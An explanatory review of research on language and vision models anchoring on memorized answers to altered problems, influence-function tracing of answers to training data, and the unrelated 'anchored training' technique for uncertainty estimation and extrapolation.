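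Other tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond the VLMBias pictures and beyond counting. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of the counting questions about altered pictures correctly and gave the usual answer to 84.5%. On altered medical images, it was right 31.5% of the time and gave the answer suggested by prior knowledge 66.3% of the time. It did much better on industrial images, answering 85.1% correctly.

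## Language models given altered versions of familiar problems

In a well-known riddle, a prisoner must choose between three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The third door is safe because the lion has starved to death. Now suppose the first door leads to an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food. The first door is clearly the safe one, but a language model may still choose the third door.

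A language model writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. A famous riddle may appear many times in the pretraining data, nearly always with the same solution. Altering the riddle creates an edited-input test much like the pictures of five-legged dogs, except that the model's errors can't come from misreading a picture.

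### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles so that a plain reading gives the answer. They gave both versions to nine language models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the answers and accepted any that made logical sense.

The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right on average, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% right, than on the genuine ones, with 50.5%. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

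| Model | Genuine riddles, right | Altered riddles, right | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
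| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The models used wordplay or some other trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. This figure includes newly invented tricks as well as remembered ones, so it doesn't measure how often the models gave the old answer. Looking for a trick is also fairly reasonable when a question is phrased like a riddle and ends with "How is that possible?" People mostly read the same questions literally, but they probably knew fewer of the originals, and the researchers excluded answers from anyone who recognised a riddle.

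The memory test is better evidence of anchoring. When a model could reproduce a riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve the genuine version and less likely to solve the altered one. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for genuine riddles and by 0.76 for altered ones. A 50% chance of a right answer would become 59% for a genuine riddle and 43% for an altered one. The analysis allowed for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability, so awkward wording in some altered riddles doesn't easily explain the result.

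A model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and several have since been replaced by newer models, so the scores may understate what current systems can do with extended reasoning.

Rewording a question without changing its answer is a weaker test, because a model that has memorized the answer will still get it right. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports that the accuracy of six older models fell by an average of 7 percentage points when exam questions were reworded to describe their subjects indirectly. Indirect descriptions are also harder to understand, which may explain some of the drop. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original four-option questions,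 barely better than guessing, which suggests that something was wrong with the test.

### Mathematics problems in reverse

Suppose a question says that a box holds 4 pencils and asks how many pencils are in 3 boxes. The answer is 12. The reversed question says that 12 pencils are packed in boxes of 4 and asks how many boxes there are. A model that answers 12 instead of 3 has given the answer to the original question.

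In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure. A program hides one number in an existing problem, adds the original answer as a known fact and makes the hidden number the new unknown. A language model rewrites the result to read naturally and then tries to solve it. The researchers keep the new problem only if it has a single solution and doesn't give away the hidden number, and the model solves it correctly.

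They tested 20 open models, with ten attempts at each problem. Reversal didn't consistently make the problems harder. Gemma3-27B improved from 16% to 44% on one set of competition problems, while Nemotron-32B fell from 71% to 44% on problems that mix arithmetic with common sense. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of anchoring, and how often a model returned the original answer is a more useful one.

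| Source of the problems | Year | Reversed problems, right | Original answer returned | Share of wrong answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school problems | 2021 | 77% | 1.4% | 6% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 2021 | 56% | 2.9% | 7% |
| MGSM, school problems in several languages | 2022 | 61% | 1.8% | 5% |
| AIME 2024, competition problems | 2024 | 18% | 1.1% | 1% |
| AIME 2025, competition problems | 2025 | 23% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
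| AgentCoMa, arithmetic and common sense | 2026 | 39% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last column divides the share of original answers by the models' average error rate. This gives an upper limit on the share of mistakes that repeated the original answer, because the reversed problem occasionally has the same answer as the original. Even for the oldest problems, at most one in ten mistakes repeated the original answer, whereas most mistakes on altered pictures were familiar numbers.

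The models returned the original answer less often on newer benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues see this as consistent with memorisation, since older problems have had more time to enter training data. But the range of possible answers also differs between benchmarks. AIME answers can be any whole number up to 999, so a wrong answer is less likely to match the original by chance than on school problems with small numbers.

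A more serious problem is that the reversed question contains the original answer. A model that returns this answer may have copied it from the prompt, which is closer to psychological anchoring than to anchoring on training data. A cruder version of the reversal also left the original question in the text, and the rate on GSM8K rose from 1.4% to 5.7%, presumably because some models answered the original question.

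In one case, the original answer was 20 and the reversed answer was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, although the left side is 99. The objection is sensible, since the reversed problem does ask for a negative number of feet. The false equation is harder to explain unless the model was already biased towards 20, either from training or from the problem text. Zhao and colleagues describe their evidence of memorisation as suggestive rather than conclusive.

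Training on reversed problems seems to help a little. The researchers trained four small models on 1,000 school problems and their reversed versions, and compared them with models trained on two copies of the originals. The models trained on reversed problems did better in 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, though most gains were a few points or less.

### New rules for familiar symbols

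Researchers have also changed the rules of a task instead of its wording. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models unfamiliar variants of standard tasks, such as arithmetic in unusual number bases. The models did much worse on these variants than on the standard versions, even when the prompt stated the new rule.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test with nine altered rules for arithmetic. One rule reverses the digits of every number before the calculation, then reverses the digits of the result. Under this rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01 = 322, so the answer is 223. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic gives 133. Some tests state the rule in the prompt, and others require the model to work it out from examples.

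With neither the rule nor any examples, most models scored just under 20%, which is about the share of questions where ordinary arithmetic also gives the right answer under the new rule. This isn't really an anchoring error, because nothing in such a prompt indicates that the rules have changed. GPT-5 scored 74% with eight examples and 88% with 512. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored only 41% and 51%. When the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, Qwen scored 82%, so it could apply many rules that it failed to infer.

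A control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues helps separate anchoring from the difficulty of learning any new rule. They replaced the arithmetic symbols with letters, so that "5 A 4" might mean 5 + 4, and compared this with swapping the symbols, so that "5 + 4" might mean 5 × 4. The model must infer what each symbol means in both cases, but only the swapped symbols contradict what it learned in training. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96% with the letters and 29% with the swapped symbols. With 512 examples, it scored almost 100% with the letters and 45% with the swapped symbols. This is the strongest evidence here that a familiar meaning interferes with a new one, although the researchers ran this control only on Qwen2.5 models.

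The models might also have treated the examples as mistakes. To check, the researchers gave 64 examples, each following a different rule, to Qwen2.5 14B. The model then reverted to ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of cases, compared with 14.5% when the examples all followed one rule. Evidently, it did not treat the consistent examples as mere mistakes.

With more examples, Qwen2.5 72B gave fewer ordinary answers but made more mistakes of other kinds, because it was applying the new rule incorrectly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted for mathematics gained little from extra examples, while the general-purpose version improved. Fine-tuning a model on eight of the altered rules usually didn't help with the ninth, except when the ninth rule only changed the sign of the result.

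### Remembered answers and remembered methods

A model that fails on an altered problem may have recalled the old answer or applied the old method. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, using 158 altered problems in Chinese. One problem is how many corners a square has after someone removes a side. The answer is four, but models may answer five, probably because that is the answer to the familiar puzzle in which someone cuts off a corner.

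Ten models designed to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 28% of these problems on average. Extended reasoning therefore did not reliably prevent these errors in early 2025. The researchers then added various hints to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| The right answer | 85% |
| A line of reasoning that includes the right answer | 77% |
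| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 58% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46% |
| The right answer with the original problem's reasoning | 57% |
| The original problem's answer with the right reasoning | 41% |
| The original problem's answer and reasoning | 8% |

Wu and colleagues put both the answers and the reasoning in the prompt, so their experiment shows which of two hints the models followed. It doesn't show, as they conclude, that language models' memory is anchored mainly to answers rather than to patterns of reasoning. Using a supplied answer is usually sensible. The difference also varied a great deal between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% with the right answer and the wrong reasoning, and 25% with the wrong answer and the right reasoning, but one version of Grok 3 Mini scored 55% and 52%.

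The question remains open for altered problems. Settling it would require connecting a model's output to the training documents behind it.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

The removal test is too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so researchers estimate its result with an influence function. It uses a single trained model and asks how the answer would change if one document counted slightly less in training:

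$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's error on the training document $z$, and $L(q)$ is its error on the answer being traced, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Each gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the error responds to small changes in the weights. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training error curves when the weights change. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would measure only the similarity between the two gradients. Including it accounts for the fact that removing a document moves the weights furthest in directions that the other documents barely constrain. Dividing $I$ by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in $L(q)$ if $z$ were removed, so a large positive value means the document supported the answer.

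In a simple case, a model predicts the same number for every input. Fitted to the outputs 0, 1 and 4, it predicts their average, 1.67. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the last example is 1.67 − 4 = −2.33 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing that example is −2.33/3, or −0.78. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 0.5, a change of −1.17. The estimate is a third too small because it treats removing a whole example as a very small adjustment. With a million examples, the discrepancy would be negligible.

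For a large language model, the Hessian has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it, for instance by treating the model's layers as independent. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which developers of large models rarely aim for. Retraining, where possible, is therefore an important check on the estimates.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points and solving linear equations.

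The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents. This was true for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them ranked below the top 500.

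The documents that ranked highly for influence on the mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, they included computer code and textbook formulas for finding a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Individual documents generally had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving worked solutions.

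This is still dependence on training examples, but the model carries over a method. That usually helps, since a method such as the slope formula works for any two points. On an altered riddle, the same kind of dependence would supply the wrong method, such as looking for a second meaning of a word. Ruis and colleagues didn't test altered problems, so this connection is plausible but not a finding.

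The researchers didn't trace the influence of fine-tuning, and their sample covered only part of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant. They also repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such shared influence. In a separate check, removing influential examples from the fine-tuning data and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

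### How far to trust the tracing

Later work only partly supports the method. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or point of grammar, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

For one point of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For words such as "himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while a simple word-matching search reached 100%. Results were also poor for facts: in the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With one of the methods, most mentioned only one part.

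The method may not fully explain the poor result for facts. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions about roughly 660 of the facts that its training data covered well. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained it after removing every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The new model still answered about 400 of them correctly. The filter may have missed some wordings, and some correct answers may be guesses based on what is common, but the result suggests that a model's recall of many facts doesn't depend on a recognisable set of sentences. The memorisation score used for images would be low for any one of those sentences.

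*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this difficulty by teaching models invented facts, which they can only have learned from known documents. Checking by retraining still takes a lot of computation, even for grammar, with about 5,700 GPU hours reported in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

Gradients may also reflect the form of an answer more than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) converted five sets of questions into seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Gradient similarity was about 0.4 between different sets in similar formats, but about zero between the same questions in very different formats. The study used fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, without the Hessian, so it doesn't overturn the results of Ruis and colleagues. But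 it makes their comparison with similar-looking questions especially important, and they acknowledge that formatting explained some of the shared influence they found.

Instead of doing the calculation, some systems show the user similar training passages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach because computing the Hessian was infeasible at the model's scale. A similar passage may be useful to read, but finding one doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

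### Whether language models can only copy

The failures on altered problems have led some people to make a much stronger claim, that language models can only return near copies of their training text. The best test of this claim is to give a model a problem that nobody has solved, because its training data can't contain a solution to copy.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann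 Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, shows that this proof is not an exception. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. In the analysis's wider set of 300 problems, counterexamples, which can need less original argument than a proof, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

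These results refute the strong claim but are compatible with a weaker one, that models build new arguments from methods they learned in training. Human mathematicians also rely heavily on known methods, and a new combination of them can prove something that no earlier text proved.

### Why anchoring can persist

Some models can help to prove famous conjectures while others choose the hungry lion, because an open problem has no familiar solution to mislead the model. The training data may contain failed attempts and misleading analogies, but not thousands of pages that all give the same wrong answer. An altered riddle, however, is nearly identical to a text that the model may have memorized, and its answer depends on a few changed words.

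Fascendini and colleagues asked for a single short answer without extended reasoning, whereas in mathematical research a model can make many attempts and a proof checker can reject the ones that fail.

Suppose a model knows the standard proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, which writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and their sum as 2(a + b + 1). When asked whether the sum of three odd numbers is even, the model adapts this proof and wrongly answers yes. If the third number is 2c + 1, the sum is 2(a + b + c + 1) + 1, which is odd. A proof checker such as Lean would reject any proof that this sum is even, however familiar the argument looked.

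Rejecting incorrect proofs helps most when the model sometimes finds the right argument. If it gives the anchored answer in 90% of attempts and a correct proof in 10%, a majority vote will almost always choose the anchored answer. With a checker, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one proof that passes. If the model never finds a correct argument, the checker can still reject false results, but the problem remains unsolved.

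The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the original question. If a model translates an altered problem into the familiar theorem and proves that theorem correctly, Lean will accept the proof, so a person still has to compare the two. Most riddles and everyday questions have no formal statement, so an anchored answer can pass unless a person notices the changed detail.

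## Training a network to predict from reference examples

A network can also use one of its training inputs as a reference when it makes a prediction. For an input $x$, the training program picks a reference $r$ from the training inputs and gives the network $r$ and the difference $x-r$ instead of $x$. The network learns to predict the output for $x$ whichever reference it gets. If the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the input 2 can appear as the pair $(r, x-r)$ = (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the correct output is the same for all three.

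Researchers call this technique anchoring or anchored training. Despite the name, it doesn't aim to pull predictions towards the outputs of similar examples, and the network never receives the reference's output. It is also unrelated to the "anchored ensembling" in *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* (2026), which pulls each network's weights towards its own fixed random values.

### Uncertainty from varied references

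Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* to estimate how much to trust a prediction. At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and shuffles a copy of their inputs, so that each input $x$ gets a random partner as its reference. It subtracts the reference from $x$, joins the reference and the difference into one input, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the output for $x$. A colour picture has three channels, so the joined input has six, and only the network's first layer has to change.

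At test time, the program repeats the prediction with $K$ random references, typically 10 to 20. The mean is the final prediction and the standard deviation is the estimate of uncertainty:

$$\mu(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(r_k,\,x-r_k),\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(r_k,\,x-r_k)-\mu(x)\big)^2}$$

If three references give 3.8, 4.0 and 4.5, the prediction is 4.1 and the uncertainty is about 0.36. The usual alternative, a deep ensemble, trains several networks from different starting weights and measures how much their predictions differ, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

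Adding the reference to the difference gives back $x$, so the reference provides no new information about the input. A network that learned to add the two and use only the sum would give the same answer for every reference, so its estimated uncertainty would be zero even far from the data. The method depends on training not reaching exactly that solution.

### Why shifting the data matters

The idea came from an experiment in which Thiagarajan and colleagues trained several networks from the same starting weights, but subtracted a different constant from each network's inputs. This left the examples in the same arrangement relative to one another, yet the networks learned different functions.

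A model with a single weight, $f(x)=wx$, shows how this can happen. Fitted to the example (2, 4), it gets $w=2$ and predicts 10 at x = 5. If we subtract 1 from every input, the example becomes (1, 4), so $w=4$, and the model predicts 16 for the same query, which is now x = 4. Both versions fit the example perfectly. At an original input of 2.1, they predict 4.2 and 4.4, so the gap between their predictions grows with distance from the example.

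A Gaussian kernel machine would not change at all, because its similarity depends only on the distance between two inputs. The gradient similarity of an ordinary ReLU network depends on their dot product, and subtracting $c$ from both inputs changes that:

$$(x-c)\cdot(x'-c)=x\cdot x'-c\cdot(x+x'-c)$$

Thiagarajan and colleagues use this to argue that each reference gives the network a slightly different kernel and therefore a slightly different prediction. The derivation treats the network as infinitely wide and assumes that the shifted inputs all have length one, which isn't generally true. Even if both assumptions held, the derivation would explain only why the predictions disagree. Experiments are needed to test whether they disagree most where the network is most wrong.

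On a curve with 20 training points, predictions spread most widely where there were no examples, both across 20 separately shifted networks and across one network's 20 references. As the number of training points increased from 5 to 200, the spread shrank almost to nothing.

### Tests of the uncertainty estimate

The largest test used ImageNet photographs and a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50. The anchored version got 76.1% of ordinary test images right, the same as the plain network. To get good uncertainty estimates on images, the researchers also had to crop, blur or recolour the references in every tenth training step.

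The spread separated ordinary photographs from heavily blurred copies with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.955 for a deep ensemble and 0.934 for the plain network. This task is fairly easy, since even the plain network did well. Detecting a blurred photograph of a known object is also a different problem from detecting an object of an unseen class.

The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, on 16 kinds of severe image corruption. They reduced each image's class scores in proportion to its spread. This makes the network less confident when the references disagree, without changing the label it chooses.

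| Method | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.194 |
| Anchored network, with zero as the only reference | 0.130 |
| Anchored network, average over references | 0.110 |
| Anchored network, average reduced according to the spread | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.088 |
| Best other method, trained specifically for calibration | 0.054 |

The three anchored rows use the same trained network, so the table shows where the improvement comes from. Training with references helps somewhat, averaging adds a little, and using the spread helps most. This is good evidence that the spread carries information about errors, at least for corrupted pictures.

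Uncertainty estimates also help a program choose where to evaluate a function next when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. In 20 tests, on functions of one to eight variables, the program started with 5 or 10 known values and added 25 or 50 more. In every test, anchored training found high values faster than all four alternatives, including deep ensembles and Gaussian processes, the traditional choice. It did less well on nine standard prediction tasks. Scored on the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes, it was the best of five methods on three of them.

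### Choosing the reference deliberately

Thiagarajan and colleagues treat disagreement between predictions made from different references as a sign that an input is outside the network's training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of network input to try to predict correctly in those cases. Its method, bilinear transduction, picks a reference whose difference from the query resembles a difference between two training examples. The reference and the difference are both familiar, and only their combination is new.

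Take the function x² with training inputs from 0 to 2. For any reference,

$$x^2=r^2+2r(x-r)+(x-r)^2$$

| Query | Reference | Difference | Seen in training | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes, for example from 0 to 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes, but only from 0 to 2 | 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | No | 4 + 12 + 9 = 25 |

The formula is correct in all three rows, but the network isn't given it. The network has to learn from examples how the output depends on the difference, and no two training inputs are 3 apart. Every other reference is even further from 5. The method can therefore work only for inputs up to 4 here, which is one width of the training range past its edge. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment with a different function, where predictions were accurate for about one width on either side of the training range and then failed.

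### The conditions for success

Even for the query 3, the network has never seen the reference 2 together with the difference 1, since that pair is the query itself. An unrestricted network could predict anything there. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore restrict its form to a sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the difference and the other only on the reference:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(x-r)\,g_k(r)$$

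Ordinary neural networks learn the functions $f_k$ and $g_k$. The simplest case is the function $2^x$, which needs only one product because $2^x=2^{x-r}\cdot 2^r$. Suppose the network has learned the following values.

| | Difference 0 | Difference 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reference 2 | 4 | ? |

With a single product, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing value is 8, the correct value of 2³. The same principle applies to the function x², but it needs three products, one for each term of its formula, so determining a missing value requires more known values.

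The paper proves that the method works under three conditions. First, the training data must contain every pairing within some block of references and differences. They must also contain the new references with the block's differences, and the new differences with the block's references, like the three known cells above. Second, the true function must be a sum of $p$ products of this kind. Third, all $p$ parts must vary enough within the block for the network to tell them apart. If the training error is also small enough, then

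$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}\times\kappa^2\left(1+64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

Both errors are mean squared errors. $M$ is a bound on the size of the true output, $\sigma$ measures how clearly the least visible part varies, and $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows as coverage gets thinner. The guarantee is loose, since even with perfect coverage and $M$ twice $\sigma$, the test error could still be about a thousand times the training error.

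The method suits repeating functions. A sine wave needs only two products, since sin(r + d) = sin r cos d + cos r sin d. In experiments with training inputs from 20 to 40, the method correctly continued a sawtooth and a more complicated repeating curve to inputs between 10 and 50, while ordinary networks failed. It also continued a repeating pattern whose height grew with each repetition.

It did much worse on an eighth-degree polynomial, with training inputs from −1 to 1 and test inputs out to 1.6 on either side. These test inputs are well within one width of the data, and the polynomial satisfies the second condition because expanding it, as with x², gives a sum of nine products. I suspect the third condition is the problem. High powers of x look very alike between −1 and 1, so the data hardly distinguish the nine parts and the guarantee becomes almost worthless.

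### Robot tasks

Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on predicting where to grasp an object. In the pushing task, for example, all the training goals were on one side of the table and all the test goals were on the other. The results table gives the average distance from the correct grasp point or goal. The middle column shows results for a control network that gets the same references and differences but isn't restricted to sums of products.

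| Task | Ordinary network | References, no restriction | Bilinear transduction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a bottle, mug or teapot | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 | – |
| Reaching a goal | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Striking a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

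Adding references alone clearly helped only in pushing, and with the robot hand it produced a larger error than the ordinary network's. Most of the improvement came from the restriction to products. Some tasks were also easier than they look, since a plain linear model did just as well at reaching. When the researchers put a layer of sine functions in front of every model, the unrestricted network with references did better than bilinear transduction on the last two tasks.

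In the grasping task, the test objects were the three training objects in new positions and sizes. The training program also paired bottles only with bottles, mugs with mugs and teapots with teapots. In a separate comparison, removing this restriction raised the error from 0.027 to 0.068. A second network, which learned from 600 labelled pairs which examples to pair, reduced it to 0.024. The method therefore needs a sensible way to choose which examples to compare, and a description of the inputs that makes subtracting one from another meaningful. For grasping, the researchers reduced each object's shape to 12 numbers.

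### Materials with record properties

People searching for new materials usually want one with a more extreme property than any known material. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) tested bilinear transduction on this problem by withholding the 5% of materials or molecules with the highest values of each property.

It had the lowest average error on all four properties of molecules and on 10 of 12 properties of solids. CrabNet, an existing model, was slightly better on the other two, thermal expansion and one of two band gap datasets. The size of the gains varied a lot. For the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water, the error was 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the next best model. For refractive index and elastic anisotropy, both properties of solids, the lead was far smaller than the uncertainty.

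Segal and colleagues also measured how well each model identified the most extreme candidates, which matters more in a search. In one database, the method's precision for bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative. But simple linear regression was more precise on thermal conductivity (0.15 versus 0.09), and the method was no better than the best alternative on three of the four molecular properties. Its most striking score was 0.67 for the strength of steels, where all the others scored zero, but that test set contained only about 30 steels.

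Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers formed the training pairs. They always chose a reference with a lower value than the material to predict, so the network was trained only on cases where the answer was higher than the reference's value. That helps when the test values are above the training range, and the other models' training had no equivalent. A comparison with a network trained on pairs in both directions would show how much this matters.

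One of their examples shows that the method can still depend on a training example very similar to the query. To predict the bulk modulus of B₄ReU, a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, it used BiHoPd as the reference. The difference between these two resembled the difference between B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, both in the training data. B₄ReTh differs from the query only in having thorium instead of uranium, and the two elements are close together in the periodic table. The analogy may correct for that change, but the prediction still depends on B₄ReTh.

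### Anchored training on images

In *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 5 references to all 50,000 training images. The number of references made almost no difference to accuracy on corrupted test images, although more references should give a network more varied pairs to learn from. Networks trained with anchoring were 0.5 to 1 percentage points more accurate on these images than networks with standard training.

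With 50,000 images, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of input and reference. Training passes over the data 200 times, so the network sees 10 million pairs, or 0.4% of them. The researchers argue that because the network sees so few of the pairs, it may learn to ignore the reference and classify from the difference alone. This would fail if the inputs were single numbers, because a difference of 1 is possible for any input. But it can work for photographs, because subtracting one from another leaves a mixture of the two in which the object is often still recognisable.

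The proposed remedy is reference masking. In a fifth of the training batches on ImageNet, and a quarter on CIFAR, the program replaces the reference with zeros, leaves the difference unchanged, and trains the network to give every class the same probability. A network that relied only on the difference would still make confident predictions on these batches, so training penalises that reliance.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The ImageNet results come from a transformer, SWINv2-B, and "severe" means the highest of five levels of corruption.

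| Test images | Standard training | Plain anchored training | With reference masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe corruption | 58.7 | 59.8 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, severe corruption | 34.1 | 34.8 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet, severe corruption | 41.9 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet, severe synthetic noise | 53.8 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet classes, art and other renditions | 45.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
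| ImageNet classes, sketches | 31.9 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

Masking clearly helps with corrupted images and doesn't hurt performance on ordinary ones. With this network, it does no better than plain anchored training on sketches. The anchored ImageNet networks trained for 330 passes over the data, compared with 300 for the standard ones, which may explain a little of their lead. On CIFAR, the training lengths were equal.

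The gain doesn't prove that the network had been ignoring its references. Masking also teaches it to be unsure about strange mixtures of pictures, which might by itself help with corrupted images. Training an ordinary network to be unsure about the same mixtures would be a useful control. Other techniques also provide some of the same benefit. On severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, masking added about 4 points to standard training with simple changes such as flips, but only 1 point when the training already used PixMix, which blends complex patterns into the pictures.

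Results were mixed for recognising images that belong to none of the known classes. The AUROC of one transformer, ViT-B/16, rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on a difficult set of unknown objects, but its average across three older sets fell slightly.

Choosing the reference carefully didn't help either. Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared using a single reference, averaging over ten random ones, and searching for the best of 50 with Netanyahu and colleagues' method. All three gave about the same accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, although the search took far longer. This isn't very surprising, since the pixel-by-pixel difference between two photographs has no simple relation to the difference between their labels. The vision networks also lacked the restriction to sums of products, which had accounted for most of the improvement in the robot tasks.

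### Larger models

The largest network in these image experiments has 88 million parameters, while the small vision-language model Moondream has two billion. The results only partly support Narayanaswamy and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit grows with network size. From the smallest SWINv2 network to the largest, the gain on art and other renditions rose from 0.3 to 1.5 to 2.5 points, but the gain on severely corrupted images showed no clear trend, going from 2.9 to 1.5 to 3.3 points.

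They also point out that the best results on unfamiliar images usually come from fine-tuning large pretrained models or averaging the weights of several, and they recommend combining these approaches with anchored training. As a step in that direction, they kept a pretrained ViT-B/16 fixed and trained only a new final layer for other tasks. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.1% to 82.8%, and a classifier trained on photographs improved from 25.9% to 28.0% on sketches. But the pretrained network had learned with references and masking, so these tests don't show whether the method can improve a large model already trained in the ordinary way.
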